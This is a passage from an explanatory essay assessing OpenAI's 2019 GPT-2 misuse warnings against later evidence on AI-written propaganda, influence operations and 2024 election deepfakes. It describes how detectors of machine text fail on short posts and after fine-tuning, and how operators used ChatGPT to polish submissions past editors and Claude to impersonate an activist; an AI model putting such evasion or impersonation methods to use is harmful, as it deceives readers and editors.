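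The models quickly picked up the vocabulary of their sources, and their outputs fell into distinct ideological groups. They also made mistakes a human recruiter would not. The white supremacist model called for the destruction of Christianity for several lines before it returned to attacking Islam, apparently because its sources quoted opposing arguments to rebut them. The study showed that someone with modest skills could produce passable propaganda, but it involved about 50 texts per ideology and did not test whether the propaganda persuaded anyone.

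OpenAI's best detector could tell the full model's text from human writing with about 95% accuracy. The test used equal numbers of human and machine passages, but on a real platform people might write nearly all the posts. Suppose that 1,000 posts in a million come from a machine and that the detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It would flag 950 machine posts and 49,950 human ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged posts would be machine-written. With 99.9% accuracy, about half would be. OpenAI estimated in August that a working system would need accuracy between 99.9% and 99.99%.

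The 95% figure also applied to passages of roughly 350 words. Accuracy fell below 90% for texts shorter than about 70 words, which includes many social media posts. An adversary could fine-tune the model to evade detection. When OpenAI fine-tuned it on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of a simpler detector dropped to 76%.

But platforms also had defenses that didn't depend on who or what wrote the text. They already caught spammers by looking at how quickly an account posted, how many accounts shared an internet address and who was connected to whom. Solaiman and colleagues found this somewhat reassuring, because it meant that cheaper text alone would not get a campaign past the platforms. In terms of the four links, GPT-2 made false text easier to produce but did little to help it reach people.

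### Copies of GPT-2

OpenAI had acknowledged in February that other researchers could reproduce its work. Howard expected a copy to take at least a couple of months and cost about $100,000. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, although none had published a full-size version.

Later that month two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a copy of GPT-2. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, put the cost at about $50,000 of computing time, which Google provided. The students had never worked on language models before. They adapted code from Grover, a similar model by the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington, and their copy performed about as well as GPT-2 on most standard tests. They also published the web text they had collected to train it. People were still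 downloading the text nearly 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

Copying the model was not easy, though. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, trained a model of the same size on at least as much hardware as OpenAI had used, but it was far worse. On one test of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among, GPT-2 scored 8.6 and Leahy's model scored 109, as Leahy reported in *Addendum*. Leahy had intended to publish the model but decided against it after discussions with other researchers, including some at OpenAI.

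Withholding GPT-2 therefore delayed people without money or expertise by about six months. It delayed a well-funded government for as long as that government took to train its own version. Howard had pointed out in February that governments were the more serious threat.

Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, later suspected that delaying GPT-2's release had led more people to replicate it, because many of them wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. Clark (2024), in *Import AI 375*, estimated that the cost of training such a model had fallen from at most $100,000 to between $250 and $500 in five years. With costs falling that fast, OpenAI could not have kept models like GPT-2 scarce for long by withholding its own.

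### Did the delay prevent harm?

OpenAI may have reported no misuse because its fear was wrong, because GPT-2 was not yet good enough to cause the harms OpenAI feared, or because the delay worked. If the fear was wrong, later and better models should not have brought the four misuses either. If GPT-2 was not good enough, misuse should have appeared only once models improved, whether or not OpenAI had delayed GPT-2. If the delay prevented harm, misuse should have increased when the full model or a good copy became available.

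The Brown students' copy provides a rough test of the last explanation. Anyone could download it by the end of August, at least two months before OpenAI released its own full model, yet Solaiman and colleagues had seen no significant move toward misusing language models by November. This suggests that OpenAI's caution does not explain the lack of observed misuse, although the copy was less famous than the original and two months is a short time.

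The smaller releases also suggest that few people were eager to flood websites with machine-written text, since anyone who was could have started with those versions. Even the smallest, public since February, could write convincing fake Yelp and Amazon reviews after fine-tuning, as a separate research team showed in 2019. From August anyone could use the 774-million-parameter version, whose text readers found almost as credible as the full model's.

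The delay may still have helped by giving others time to prepare. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the delay's purpose as allowing time to test the model for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. Several teams built detectors in those nine months, partly with samples OpenAI had published. But according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Cohen argued that withholding the model slowed this work, since large language models were the best tools for identifying their own output. Detectors trained on one model's text also tended to do worse on text from models with different training data, so work on GPT-2 offered limited protection against its successors.

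Solaiman and colleagues found no spammer who tried to obtain the full model and gave up, and Clark's retrospective doesn't mention a jump in machine-written spam after November 2019. Either might have been direct evidence that the delay prevented harm.

Clark's account mostly supports the view that the fear was premature. By 2024, Clark wrote, all four misuses had happened, but mostly with much better systems released far later, and they had so far mattered less than OpenAI expected. Clark thinks the lab erred by asking what an evil OpenAI would do with the technology, when few groups had comparable skills. Misuse at scale required tools that anyone could operate. Clark helped write the original warning and has an interest in how people remember it, but still concedes that OpenAI misjudged both the timing and the severity. Evidence from later models is needed to show how large the misuse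 became.

### Rehearsal or publicity

OpenAI also withheld GPT-2 because it wanted AI researchers to practice deciding what to publish before they built something that could do great damage. This reason applied whether or not GPT-2 itself was dangerous. Clark told MIT Technology Review in August 2019 that the field would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one because none existed.

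OpenAI treated the decision partly as a rehearsal from the start, before it could know whether the predicted harm would appear. In the February announcement, OpenAI called the decision an "experiment in responsible disclosure" and said it hoped this would serve as a case study. In November, the lab acknowledged that others had released larger models since August, but said it had kept to its schedule to give the community an example of a complete staged release. By then, a delay could no longer prevent people from getting such models, so the rehearsal was clearly an important motive.

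As a rehearsal, OpenAI's decision succeeded if others adopted the practice, and some did. Grover's developers released it in stages, Hugging Face kept back some of its models, and Leahy withheld a full-size copy of GPT-2. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some experts still recommended staged release. It also describes how staged release can fail. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, but the model leaked 12 days later.

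Many researchers thought OpenAI mainly wanted attention. The technology publisher Packt collected some of their reactions. AI researcher Anima Anandkumar accused the lab of hyping its work, spreading fear and obstructing science. Mark Riedl, also an AI researcher, called the decision a "win-win-win" for OpenAI because it had done good work, made the work seem more impressive by hiding it, and got to talk about saving the world. Matt Gardner complained that journalists had seen results from the large model before any researchers Gardner knew of. Others defended the lab. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that AI research could not progress sustainably unless researchers considered how people might misuse their models.

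OpenAI replied that it was uncertain about the danger and wanted to start a discussion. Its later conduct partly supports this. It revisited the decision within about six months, as it had promised in February. It also published its detector, shared the model with critics of disinformation and extremism, and reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse, which undercut its warning. A lab that wanted only headlines would have had little reason to do all this. But the briefing of journalists shows that OpenAI also sought publicity, though it may have sincerely held the fear it was publicizing. Only records of the internal discussions could show how much each motive mattered.

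The people involved still disagree about why OpenAI withheld GPT-2. In 2025 OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* described the decision as a case of "outsized caution". It attributed this caution to an earlier belief that AI with human-level abilities would arrive in a sudden jump, so that labs could prepare only by practicing on weaker systems. Miles Brundage, who took part in the 2019 decision and later led policy research at the company, called this a rewriting of history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He said that the expectation of a sudden jump played no part in the decision, and that many security experts had thanked OpenAI for its caution.

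Brundage's larger objection was that, under the new account, safety concerns counted as alarmist unless someone could show overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. The absence of misuse in 2019 doesn't justify that standard. In February OpenAI did not know how convincing readers would find the text, whether anyone was preparing to misuse it or how soon others would copy it, and it used the delay to find out. Researchers who wanted the largest model had to wait nine months. Whether the delay was justified depends on how likely serious misuse seemed at the time, and OpenAI never gave a numerical estimate of that.

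### How GPT-2 scores on the four links

| Link | Evidence on GPT-2 itself, to November 2019 |
|---|---|
| Capability | Partly present. It could write credible news stories, extremist propaganda and fake reviews, but not reliably. Clark concedes that OpenAI ran no experiment on impersonation |
| Use | OpenAI found talk of spam and phishing but no working tools. Use by governments is unknown |
| Reach | OpenAI found no large-scale misuse |
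| Damage | None documented |

People read "too dangerous to release" as a forecast that GPT-2 would cause a flood of machine-written falsehoods. That did not happen. Such a flood would have been hard to miss, and OpenAI was looking for one. A government could have used GPT-2 secretly without public forums revealing it. OpenAI's actual warnings were about language models in general, so nothing that happened with GPT-2 alone could have proved them wrong.

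## AI-written propaganda after GPT-2, 2020 to 2026

The models that followed GPT-2 were a fairer test of OpenAI's 2019 warnings. GPT-3, introduced in mid-2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and wrote far more reliably. Customers could use it only through OpenAI's servers, so the company could see their requests and cut off their access.

GPT-3 played no visible part in the 2020 American election. Raterink (2021) wrote in *Assessing the risks of language model "deepfakes" to democracy* that synthetic text had no impact on the campaign, and that verified political influencers and media figures spread most of the misleading content. Propagandists still had trouble getting access to the best models, keeping the text on topic and evading the platforms' defenses against fake accounts. But Raterink also wrote that foreign "content farms", websites that turn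 out large numbers of cheap articles, could later pose as American news outlets and use language models to write faster.

### Warnings about GPT-3 and LLaMA

*Truth, Lies, and Automation*, published in May 2021 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, tested GPT-3 on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. It reported that the model excelled at writing many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial. GPT-3 did reasonably well at rewriting news articles to suit a different viewpoint, though that test was small. It could also imitate the style of the QAnon conspiracy theory, but the researchers did not know how potential followers would respond. In a survey, five short messages written by GPT-3 and selected by people doubled the share of respondents who opposed sanctions on China.

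CSET concluded that GPT-3 could not replace everyone in a disinformation operation but could help them produce far more messages. It thought China and Russia could run such a system, but it did not know whether they would choose to. It described a flood of automated messages as a matter of "plausibility—but not inevitability". Accounts of this carefully worded warning dropped its conditions as quickly as accounts of the GPT-2 warning had. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) called the results "nothing less than frightening", and a notice on CSET's own website said they revealed "an inevitable future".

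The next alarm was about public access to the models. In February 2023 Meta offered researchers LLaMA, a family of language models that they could run on their own computers, and within about a week someone posted the files online for anyone to download. Nobody could recall the downloaded copies or block propagandists from using them, as a company can when it keeps a model on its own servers. That June, the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about LLaMA's potential misuse for spam, fraud and harassment. Their letter was another warning that gave no date or scale for the harm.

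*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, a January 2023 report that built on an October 2021 workshop, listed as an open question when easy-to-use text generators would become public. It argued that such tools could lead propagandists without technical skills to rely on language models. OpenAI had released ChatGPT, which was much simpler for ordinary users than earlier tools, six weeks before the report appeared.

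### Whether AI text persuades readers

In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-3's writing with real propaganda. They started with six short articles from covert campaigns that probably served Iran or Russia. They had GPT-3 write three new versions of each article, giving it a sentence or two containing the article's main point and, as examples of style, three propaganda articles on other subjects.

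In a December 2021 survey of 8,221 Americans, each person first said whether they agreed with the main claims of four of six propaganda articles, without reading them. They then read articles on the other two topics, some written by GPT-3 and some by the original propagandists, and said whether they agreed with those claims as well.

Among people who had read nothing on a topic, 24.4% agreed with the claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read the real propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version. GPT-3's version therefore raised agreement by about 83% as much as the real propaganda did. Two of GPT-3's 18 articles failed to make the intended point. Without them, agreement rose to 45.6%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the result for the real propaganda.

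Goldstein and colleagues also gave GPT-3 better-written instructions and examples, then counted only the most persuasive of its three articles on each topic. Agreement reached 52.7%, higher than for the originals. This figure probably overstates how persuasive the method is, because the researchers used the survey results to pick the best articles, and the highest of three estimates is usually high partly by luck. A propagandist would have to run a similar survey to know which articles to pick.

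The experiment shows that AI text can persuade people who read it about as well as human propaganda does, but not how well either works outside a survey. Some claims were obscure, such as that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border, and people with no opinion on a subject may accept the first thing they read about it. Participants also answered right after reading. Goldstein and colleagues argue that their estimates may be too low, since newer models write better and a campaign could show people many articles instead of one. But a campaign can do that only if people keep coming back.

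The result was similar for short messages. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes an experiment by Spitale and colleagues in which 697 people in five countries could not distinguish GPT-3's tweets from those of real users. They were slightly worse at recognizing false tweets written by GPT-3 (average score 0.89) than false tweets written by people (0.92).

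### A Russian site that switched to AI

The content farm that Raterink had imagined appeared in 2023. That December, the BBC and researchers at Clemson University revealed that DC Weekly, which looked like a Washington news site, was part of a Russian influence operation. Until September its operators had mostly copied articles from the Russian state broadcaster RT and a far-right American site, The Gateway Pundit. Around September 20 they began using GPT-3 to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media. The date is known because they carelessly published some of the model's notes, such as a note that an article "adopts a cynical tone when discussing the US government".

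Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, used this switch as a natural experiment. They collected 22,889 articles that the site published between April and November 2023, and found that it published 2.4 times as many articles a day after adopting AI. To avoid exaggerating the increase, they excluded the two months before the switch, when output had dropped, and used the busier months before that as the baseline. They could not rule out that something else, such as the operation's budget, changed at the same time.

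They also concluded that the site covered a wider range of topics. Their measure was entropy, which for each article is

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*,

where each *p* is the share of the article that a statistical model assigns to one of 28 topics. An article about a single topic scores zero, and one that mixes several topics scores higher. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. However, this measures how mixed each article was rather than how much ground the site covered. A site with one article purely about football and another purely about taxes would score zero. The change in sources is better evidence of wider coverage. With AI, the operators could take a mainstream or Russian-language article and give it the slant they wanted, whereas earlier they had needed to find articles that were already slanted.

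To test whether the extra volume had made the site less persuasive, Wack and colleagues showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten after. Both sets persuaded readers. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers also found the site about equally credible in both periods, with a reported difference of 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. The *p*-value implies a 95% interval from roughly −0.02 to 0.05, so a large loss of credibility is unlikely.

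None of this measures how many people read DC Weekly. One of its stories, a false claim that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, did spread widely, and tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated it on social media. But Wack and colleagues think the AI-written articles served mainly to make the site look genuine, while its operators used it to plant a small number of carefully crafted false stories. The yacht story might have spread without thousands of rewritten news items around it, and no one knows whether it changed any votes on aid to Ukraine.

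After the exposure, the operators quickly set up similar sites posing as outlets in other American cities. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) examines CopyCop, a network of news-style sites that spreads pro-Russian stories. The paper concludes from leaked prompts, repeated phrases and comparisons among seven models that Llama 3 models, which Meta released openly in 2024, most likely wrote the text.

The fear that propagandists would use open models was therefore correct. This kind of propaganda didn't start with open models, though, because DC Weekly's operators had already used a model that OpenAI controlled. The main difference with open models is that a company can no longer interrupt the operators by closing their accounts, or learn what they are doing by reading their requests.

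### How many people the operations reached

Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on propagandists it has caught using its models. It rates many of their operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. Ben Nimmo, who devised the scale, later became an investigator at OpenAI. A Category 1 operation stays on one platform, and real people rarely share its posts. A Category 2 operation uses several platforms with little more success, and a Category 3 operation shows some signs of having reached real audiences. In Category 4, established media have carried the operation's material. Category 6 operations provoke a policy response or violence.

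The first of these reports on influence operations, in May 2024, described five operations, from China, Iran, Israel and Russia. None rated above Category 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). By October, OpenAI had disrupted more than 20 operations of all kinds, including hacking. Its *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) found no sign that AI had helped any of them build a viral audience. Four networks had posted about elections, and all four were in Category 2. The case in the report that attracted the most attention was a hoax about a supposed Russian troll's use of AI.

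Later operations mostly did no better. In 2025 OpenAI reported that typical tweets from an Iranian operation called Storm-2035 drew 150 to 350 views and no likes, replies or shares. At 250 views each, a million views would require 4,000 tweets. A language model can write that many in an afternoon but, as with GPT-2, making text easier to produce does little to help it reach people. CSET had anticipated this in 2021, when it advised platforms to target fake accounts instead of trying to determine who or what had written each post.

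Some operations had larger audiences, but the figures are hard to interpret. The YouTube channel of a Russian operation known as Stop News had about 255,000 views across 50 videos, yet OpenAI (2025) saw no evidence that people shared the videos or that journalists cited them. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, August 2026) describes a fake Russian think tank. Its Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, which put the operation at the lower end of Category 3. The operators used ChatGPT to write promotional posts, but they copied most of the articles on the think tank's website. Of 36 articles that OpenAI checked, 34 had already appeared elsewhere.

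Meta found an Iran-linked network on Instagram whose meme accounts had roughly 79,400 followers, according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026). The operators made some of the memes with AI and posed as American students and activists. They also asked politicians and news outlets to collaborate, without success.

The companies' countermeasures may explain some of these small audiences. In June 2024 OpenAI cut off an operation it called A2Z, which had posted about European politics. The accounts OpenAI had identified then stopped posting throughout the election periods in the European Union, Britain and France. This is evidence that the ban stopped the posting, but most of A2Z's earlier posts had received few or no reactions, so the harm prevented was probably small. A determined group can also start again quickly, as DC Weekly's successors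 did.

### Seven invented journalists

An Iranian operation had more success by placing articles in outlets that already had readers. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, calls it "Bogus Bylines". The operators invented seven journalists, supposedly from the United States and other Western countries, and submitted articles in their names. Almost 100 articles appeared in roughly a dozen small and medium outlets between July 2025 and October 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Most were about the war between Iran and the United States and related subjects.

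In *Iran's Borrowed Faces*, Mina (2026) explains how the articles got past editors. The operators gave ChatGPT a draft in English and asked whether it met an outlet's submission guidelines. They approved the suggested changes, then asked for a cover email to the editor. Several of the journalists had social media profiles, so an editor who looked one of them up would find a biography and earlier articles.

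The Port St. Joe Star, a weekly newspaper in Florida, ran a column by one of them, "Ervin B. Hoskins". The paper's publisher did not check who Hoskins was because the column came from PeaceVoice, an organization that had supplied articles for years. PeaceVoice had not known who he was either. The articles on Daily Kos appeared on a community platform where people can publish without an editor's approval.

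OpenAI rated the operation Category 4, the highest among the operations described here. The rating reflects where the articles appeared and is weak evidence of how many people read them. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported that one of the outlets had nearly two million Facebook followers, but most followers of a page never see a given post.

It is also unclear how much AI helped the operators. They used ChatGPT to polish drafts and help with e-mails, which probably matters most to people writing in a foreign language. But in 2017, before language models could have helped, a Russian operation had used a made-up journalist called "Alice Donovan" in much the same way. The Iranian material was also not necessarily false, whereas the fears about GPT-2 were mostly about invented facts. Mina points out that an article could make a legitimate criticism of American policy while deceiving readers about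 who was making it.

A Chinese operation is a clearer example of machine-written articles in established media. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) reports that the operation used ChatGPT to generate long Spanish articles disparaging the United States, and that mainstream outlets in Latin America published them.

Propagandists have also begun to impersonate real people, another misuse that OpenAI warned about in 2019. Mina describes a case that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in September 2026. An operator gave Claude, Anthropic's model, about 8,400 Telegram posts by an Iranian activist and told it to imitate the activist's writing. The operator then used the imitations in conversations with people who, Anthropic said, did not know they were talking to an impersonator.

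### Why the effects remain unknown

*Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025) reviewed 86 articles and reports from 2019 to 2024 on how generative AI might harm the flow of information. The fear that it would undermine democratic decisions appeared in more than a third of them. Only nine claimed to measure any impact, and all nine relied on one-off laboratory studies, for example of whether people could recognize AI text or whether it affected their memory.

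Researchers often can't tell whether AI produced a text. They also rarely know how much propaganda an operation produced before it had AI, because most earlier work consists of separate case studies that nobody has combined. And people form political opinions from many sources, so even a clear change in opinion would be hard to trace to a set of articles. Wack and colleagues got around the first two problems because DC Weekly leaked its prompts and had kept a complete archive, so they could measure the site's output. They had no comparable record of its readers.

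The companies' reports are limited in a different way, since each covers only what that company detects. Operators also move between models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that an operation exposed by Anthropic came from the same actor as A2Z. OpenAI could make this connection only because Anthropic had published its findings. A propagandist who runs Llama on a private computer leaves no record with any AI company.

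Outside researchers find some of what the companies miss or don't report. In *We Say You Want a Revolution*, Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025) identified more than 50 fake profiles on X that used AI in a campaign urging Iranians to revolt. The researchers judged that the Israeli government or a contractor working closely with it was most likely responsible.

It is unclear which way this selection biases the evidence. Careless operators are easier to catch, so the undetected operations may be better at reaching people. But a campaign that reaches millions attracts journalists and investigators, so a very large success would be hard to hide for long. OpenAI also has an interest in reporting that it stops abuse early and that its models give propagandists little advantage. Its view and follower counts are more informative than its general conclusions because other people can check some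 of the counts.

Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, analyzed 112 fact checks that the British charity Full Fact published between January 2025 and March 2026. People in Britain had seen the fact-checked items tens of millions of times. The items include false statements by chatbots and many fake videos, so the collection covers more than written propaganda.

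The researchers judged that 46 of the items had substantial potential to cause a specific harm, such as unrest, financial loss or damage to health, and that the other 66 had little or none. In 24 of those 66, there was evidence that too few people had believed the claim for it to matter, and in 19 the subject was trivial. The researchers assessed what each claim could do, but did not measure how often these harms occurred. For just 33 of the 112 items, the fact-checkers stated without qualification that AI was involved. Full Fact chooses claims that seem worth checking, so the share of harmful items among all AI-made falsehoods could be quite different.

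### How the prediction scores with stronger models

| Link | Evidence | When the link was met |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | GPT-3's articles persuaded readers almost as well as real propaganda | By December 2021 |
| Use | DC Weekly's operators used GPT-3 to rewrite the news | September 2023 |
| Reach | Most known operations found few readers, but Chinese and Iranian operators placed articles in established outlets | Partly, by February 2025 |
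| Damage | Articles changed answers in surveys. Nobody has measured an effect on the public | Not shown by December 2026 |

The dates help to explain why OpenAI saw no misuse of GPT-2. The full model had been free to download since November 2019, but DC Weekly's operators, who had run the site in its final form since June 2021, copied articles by hand for more than two years and switched to AI only when they could use a much better model. This supports the view that the fear was premature, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI's nine-month delay held propagandists back. Governments may have secretly used language models before September 2023, so that is the latest possible date for their first use.

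Propagandists adopted language models, as predicted, and Raterink's description of foreign content farms came true within two and a half years. The larger fear was that machine-written falsehoods would mislead the public on a wide scale. Most of the operations that OpenAI has measured did not do this, because almost nobody saw their posts. It is too early to say whether articles in real newspapers, networks that run on open models, or undetected campaigns have done so, because the studies that could answer the question do not exist.

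## Deepfakes in the elections of 2024

Many predictions about deepfakes in 2024 had a deadline, unlike most warnings about AI-written text. In *The apocalypse that wasn't*, Schneier and Sanders (2024) count 72 countries where 3.7 billion eligible voters could go to the polls that year. Tools for cloning voices and generating realistic pictures had recently become cheap and easy to use, so these elections were the first big test of how people would use them.

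### The forecasts

Journalists had voiced the same fear before the 2020 American election. *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (2021) cites a December 2018 headline in the *Washington Times* about Vladimir Putin developing fake videos "to foment 2020 election chaos". Two weeks after the vote, *Wired* asked what had happened to the deepfake threat.

The fear returned after ChatGPT appeared. In June 2023, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt said the 2024 campaign would be full of false information and that "you can't trust anything that you see or hear", according to Axios' *The 2024 presidential race is the AI election* (2023). In September, the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa told an audience in Washington that "we'll know whether democracy lives or dies by the end of 2024", according to BenarNews' *Filipina Nobel Prize winner Ressa delivers dire warning for democracy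 in 2024*.

Ressa also spoke of a "tech-enabled Armageddon". *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) quotes this phrase as an early prediction about generative AI, but her complaint was much broader than a forecast about deepfakes. According to the broadcaster VOA, she was describing a crisis that had already begun, which she blamed mainly on technology companies' competition for attention. She thought generative AI was making it worse.

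In January 2024, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2024* (2024) ranked misinformation and disinformation as the top short-term risk, based on a September 2023 survey of more than 1,400 experts and leaders. In an article about the ranking, the Forum wrote that false information would present "one of the biggest ever challenges to the democratic process" over the next two years. The ranking gave no probability and covered false information of every kind, so it could be right even if nobody made a deepfake, though people often cite it as a prediction about AI.

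Politicians and commentators used stronger language as the elections approached. Věra Jourová, a vice president of the European Commission, compared AI disinformation to an "atomic bomb", according to the Munich Security Conference. In March, Hillary Clinton told a conference at Columbia University that "anybody who's not worried is not paying attention", according to its host, Columbia IGP. Arick Wierson, a former adviser to Michael Bloomberg, made the firmest forecast, writing in Newsweek (2024) that deepfakes "will alter, and in many cases change, the outcome of democratically-held elections" that year, but softening this to "likely" in the article's last sentence.

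Surveys recorded a lot of worry but few forecasts. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 86% of 1,345 AI researchers said that the spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 79% said the same about manipulation of public opinion. However, the question covered the next thirty years, and the researchers could have been concerned because they thought these outcomes likely or because they thought them disastrous.

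In April 2024, 78% of 1,020 American adults thought it likely that people would abuse AI "to affect" the result of the presidential election, according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2024). Elon University's *New survey finds most Americans expect AI abuses will affect 2024 election* reported this as an expectation that abuses "will affect the outcome". Someone who expected many attempts to fail would agree with the first statement but not the second.

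A few researchers predicted that little would happen. When Meta released LLaMA in 2023, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that it would not cause a large increase in misinformation, because AI lowers the cost of producing false content but not the cost of distributing it. Simon and Altay also published doubts that year. Neither the skeptics nor the researchers who expected harm attached probabilities to their claims, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for either side.

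### Counting the fakes

Kapoor and Narayanan later checked their prediction against *Wired*'s list of 78 uses of AI in elections around the world. They report in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* that 39 involved no intent to deceive. These included parodies and chatbots' wrong answers to voters' questions. A Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. Of 22 cases in which candidates or their supporters used AI for campaigning, 19 seemed intended to improve their materials rather than mislead anyone.

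Four of the other 39 cases were financial scams that used politicians' faces, which leaves 35 attempts at political deception. For each of these, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what it would have cost to make similar content without AI, for instance by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. Their estimates never exceeded a few hundred dollars. A party or a government can easily afford that, so AI added little to what they could already do. The saving matters more to a teenager with no budget, or to someone who wants a thousand different versions of a video.

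Many people who wanted to mislead voters used cheapfakes, which are misleading media made without AI, for example by cutting, slowing or relabeling real footage. One video slowed Kamala Harris's speech to make her sound drunk or unwell. In India, someone cut the word "not" from a speech in which the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi said his opponent would not win. The News Literacy Project, an American nonprofit, found cheapfakes seven times as often as AI content in its collection of misinformation about the 2024 US election.

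The Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, which researchers at Purdue University compile, also includes fakes that nobody would mistake for reality. *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* (Wack, Walker and colleagues, 2025) sorted 70 deepfakes from the 2024 US presidential race by whether they looked realistic and whether they portrayed their subject positively or negatively. Only 11.6%, or about eight, were both realistic and negative, the kind forecasters had feared. Another 10.1% were realistic and positive. The remaining 78.3% were unrealistic, such as pictures linking Donald Trump with P'Nut, a squirrel whose killing by officials had angered many Trump supporters.

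Other lists are longer. According to CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, the German Marshall Fund had 133 deepfakes related to the 2024 elections, and the International Panel on the Information Environment found 215 cases in 50 countries, or about four per country. The lists cover different periods and define a case differently, but the gaps between their totals also suggest that each missed many fakes.

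A list of fakes is weak evidence of how common they were among all the false claims voters saw. Simon and Altay collected several figures that are better evidence of this.

| Material examined | AI content |
|---|---|
| Misinformation that fact-checkers rated on Meta's platforms | Less than 1% |
| 1,695 fact checks by the organization Logically Facts | 1.35% |
| Fact checks in Bangladesh | 1.9% |
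| US election misinformation in the News Literacy Project's collection | About 6% |
| 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages in India | About 1% |
| Viral AI fakes in the British general election, counted by the Alan Turing Institute | 16 cases |
| Viral AI fakes in the EU and French elections, counted by the same institute | 11 cases |

Meta's figure may understate AI's share of election misinformation, because the company compared AI content about elections, politics and social topics with all the misinformation that fact-checkers had rated, apparently on every subject. Fact-checkers also choose what to check, and the figure counts a fake with ten views the same as one with ten million. The Turing Institute partly avoided this last problem by counting only fakes that went viral. It found no evidence that AI disinformation had meaningfully affected the British or European results.

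### New Hampshire and Slovakia

In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. The call told Democrats to save their votes for November, falsely implying that they couldn't vote in both elections. A street magician in New Orleans had made the recording in 20 minutes for $1 (Tuquero, 2024, *‘Not the AI election’*).

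Steve Kramer, the political consultant who paid for the call, said he wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million, but a jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025. Biden easily won the primary as a write-in candidate. Schneier and Sanders saw no sign that the call made much difference. Nobody measured how many people stayed at home because of it, and a human impersonator could have recorded the same message.

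The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) identifies Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023 as one reason for the alarm about deepfakes in 2024. Two days before the vote, a fake recording spread in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the election. His party then lost to Smer, the party of the pro-Russian politician Robert Fico.

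Smer beat Progressive Slovakia by about 23% to 18%. To cause that whole gap by persuading people to switch to Smer, the recording would have had to move 2.5% of all voters, or about one in eight people who would otherwise have backed Progressive Slovakia. That is a very large effect for one audio clip. A smaller effect could still have mattered, because Fico needed coalition partners, and one of them cleared the 5% threshold for entering parliament by less than a percentage point.

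No study has measured how the recording affected votes. Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik, whom Simon and Altay quote, argue that the focus on the fake obscures why many Slovaks wanted Fico to win. The country was deeply divided, many people distrusted its institutions, and pro-Russian feeling was common. These conditions may also explain why people believed and shared the recording. The recording may have affected the election, but Šimečka's subsequent loss is weak evidence that it did.

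### India and Indonesia

In India, campaigns used AI openly and on a large scale. They translated speeches into some of India's languages and created videos of candidates, celebrities and dead politicians. According to an analysis by Vandinika Shukla and Bruce Schneier, the main purpose was to reach voters, though some of this was mudslinging. Kapoor and Narayanan report that Indians used deepfakes more for trolling than for spreading false information.

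The evidence from India is especially useful because it includes private messages, which most incident lists miss. Kiran Garimella and Simon Chauchard examined two million WhatsApp messages and found AI content in fewer than two dozen of the 1,858 that had gone viral. False claims were still common in India, and the media entrepreneur Ritu Kapur said "we didn't need AI for misinformation" because politicians supplied plenty of it.

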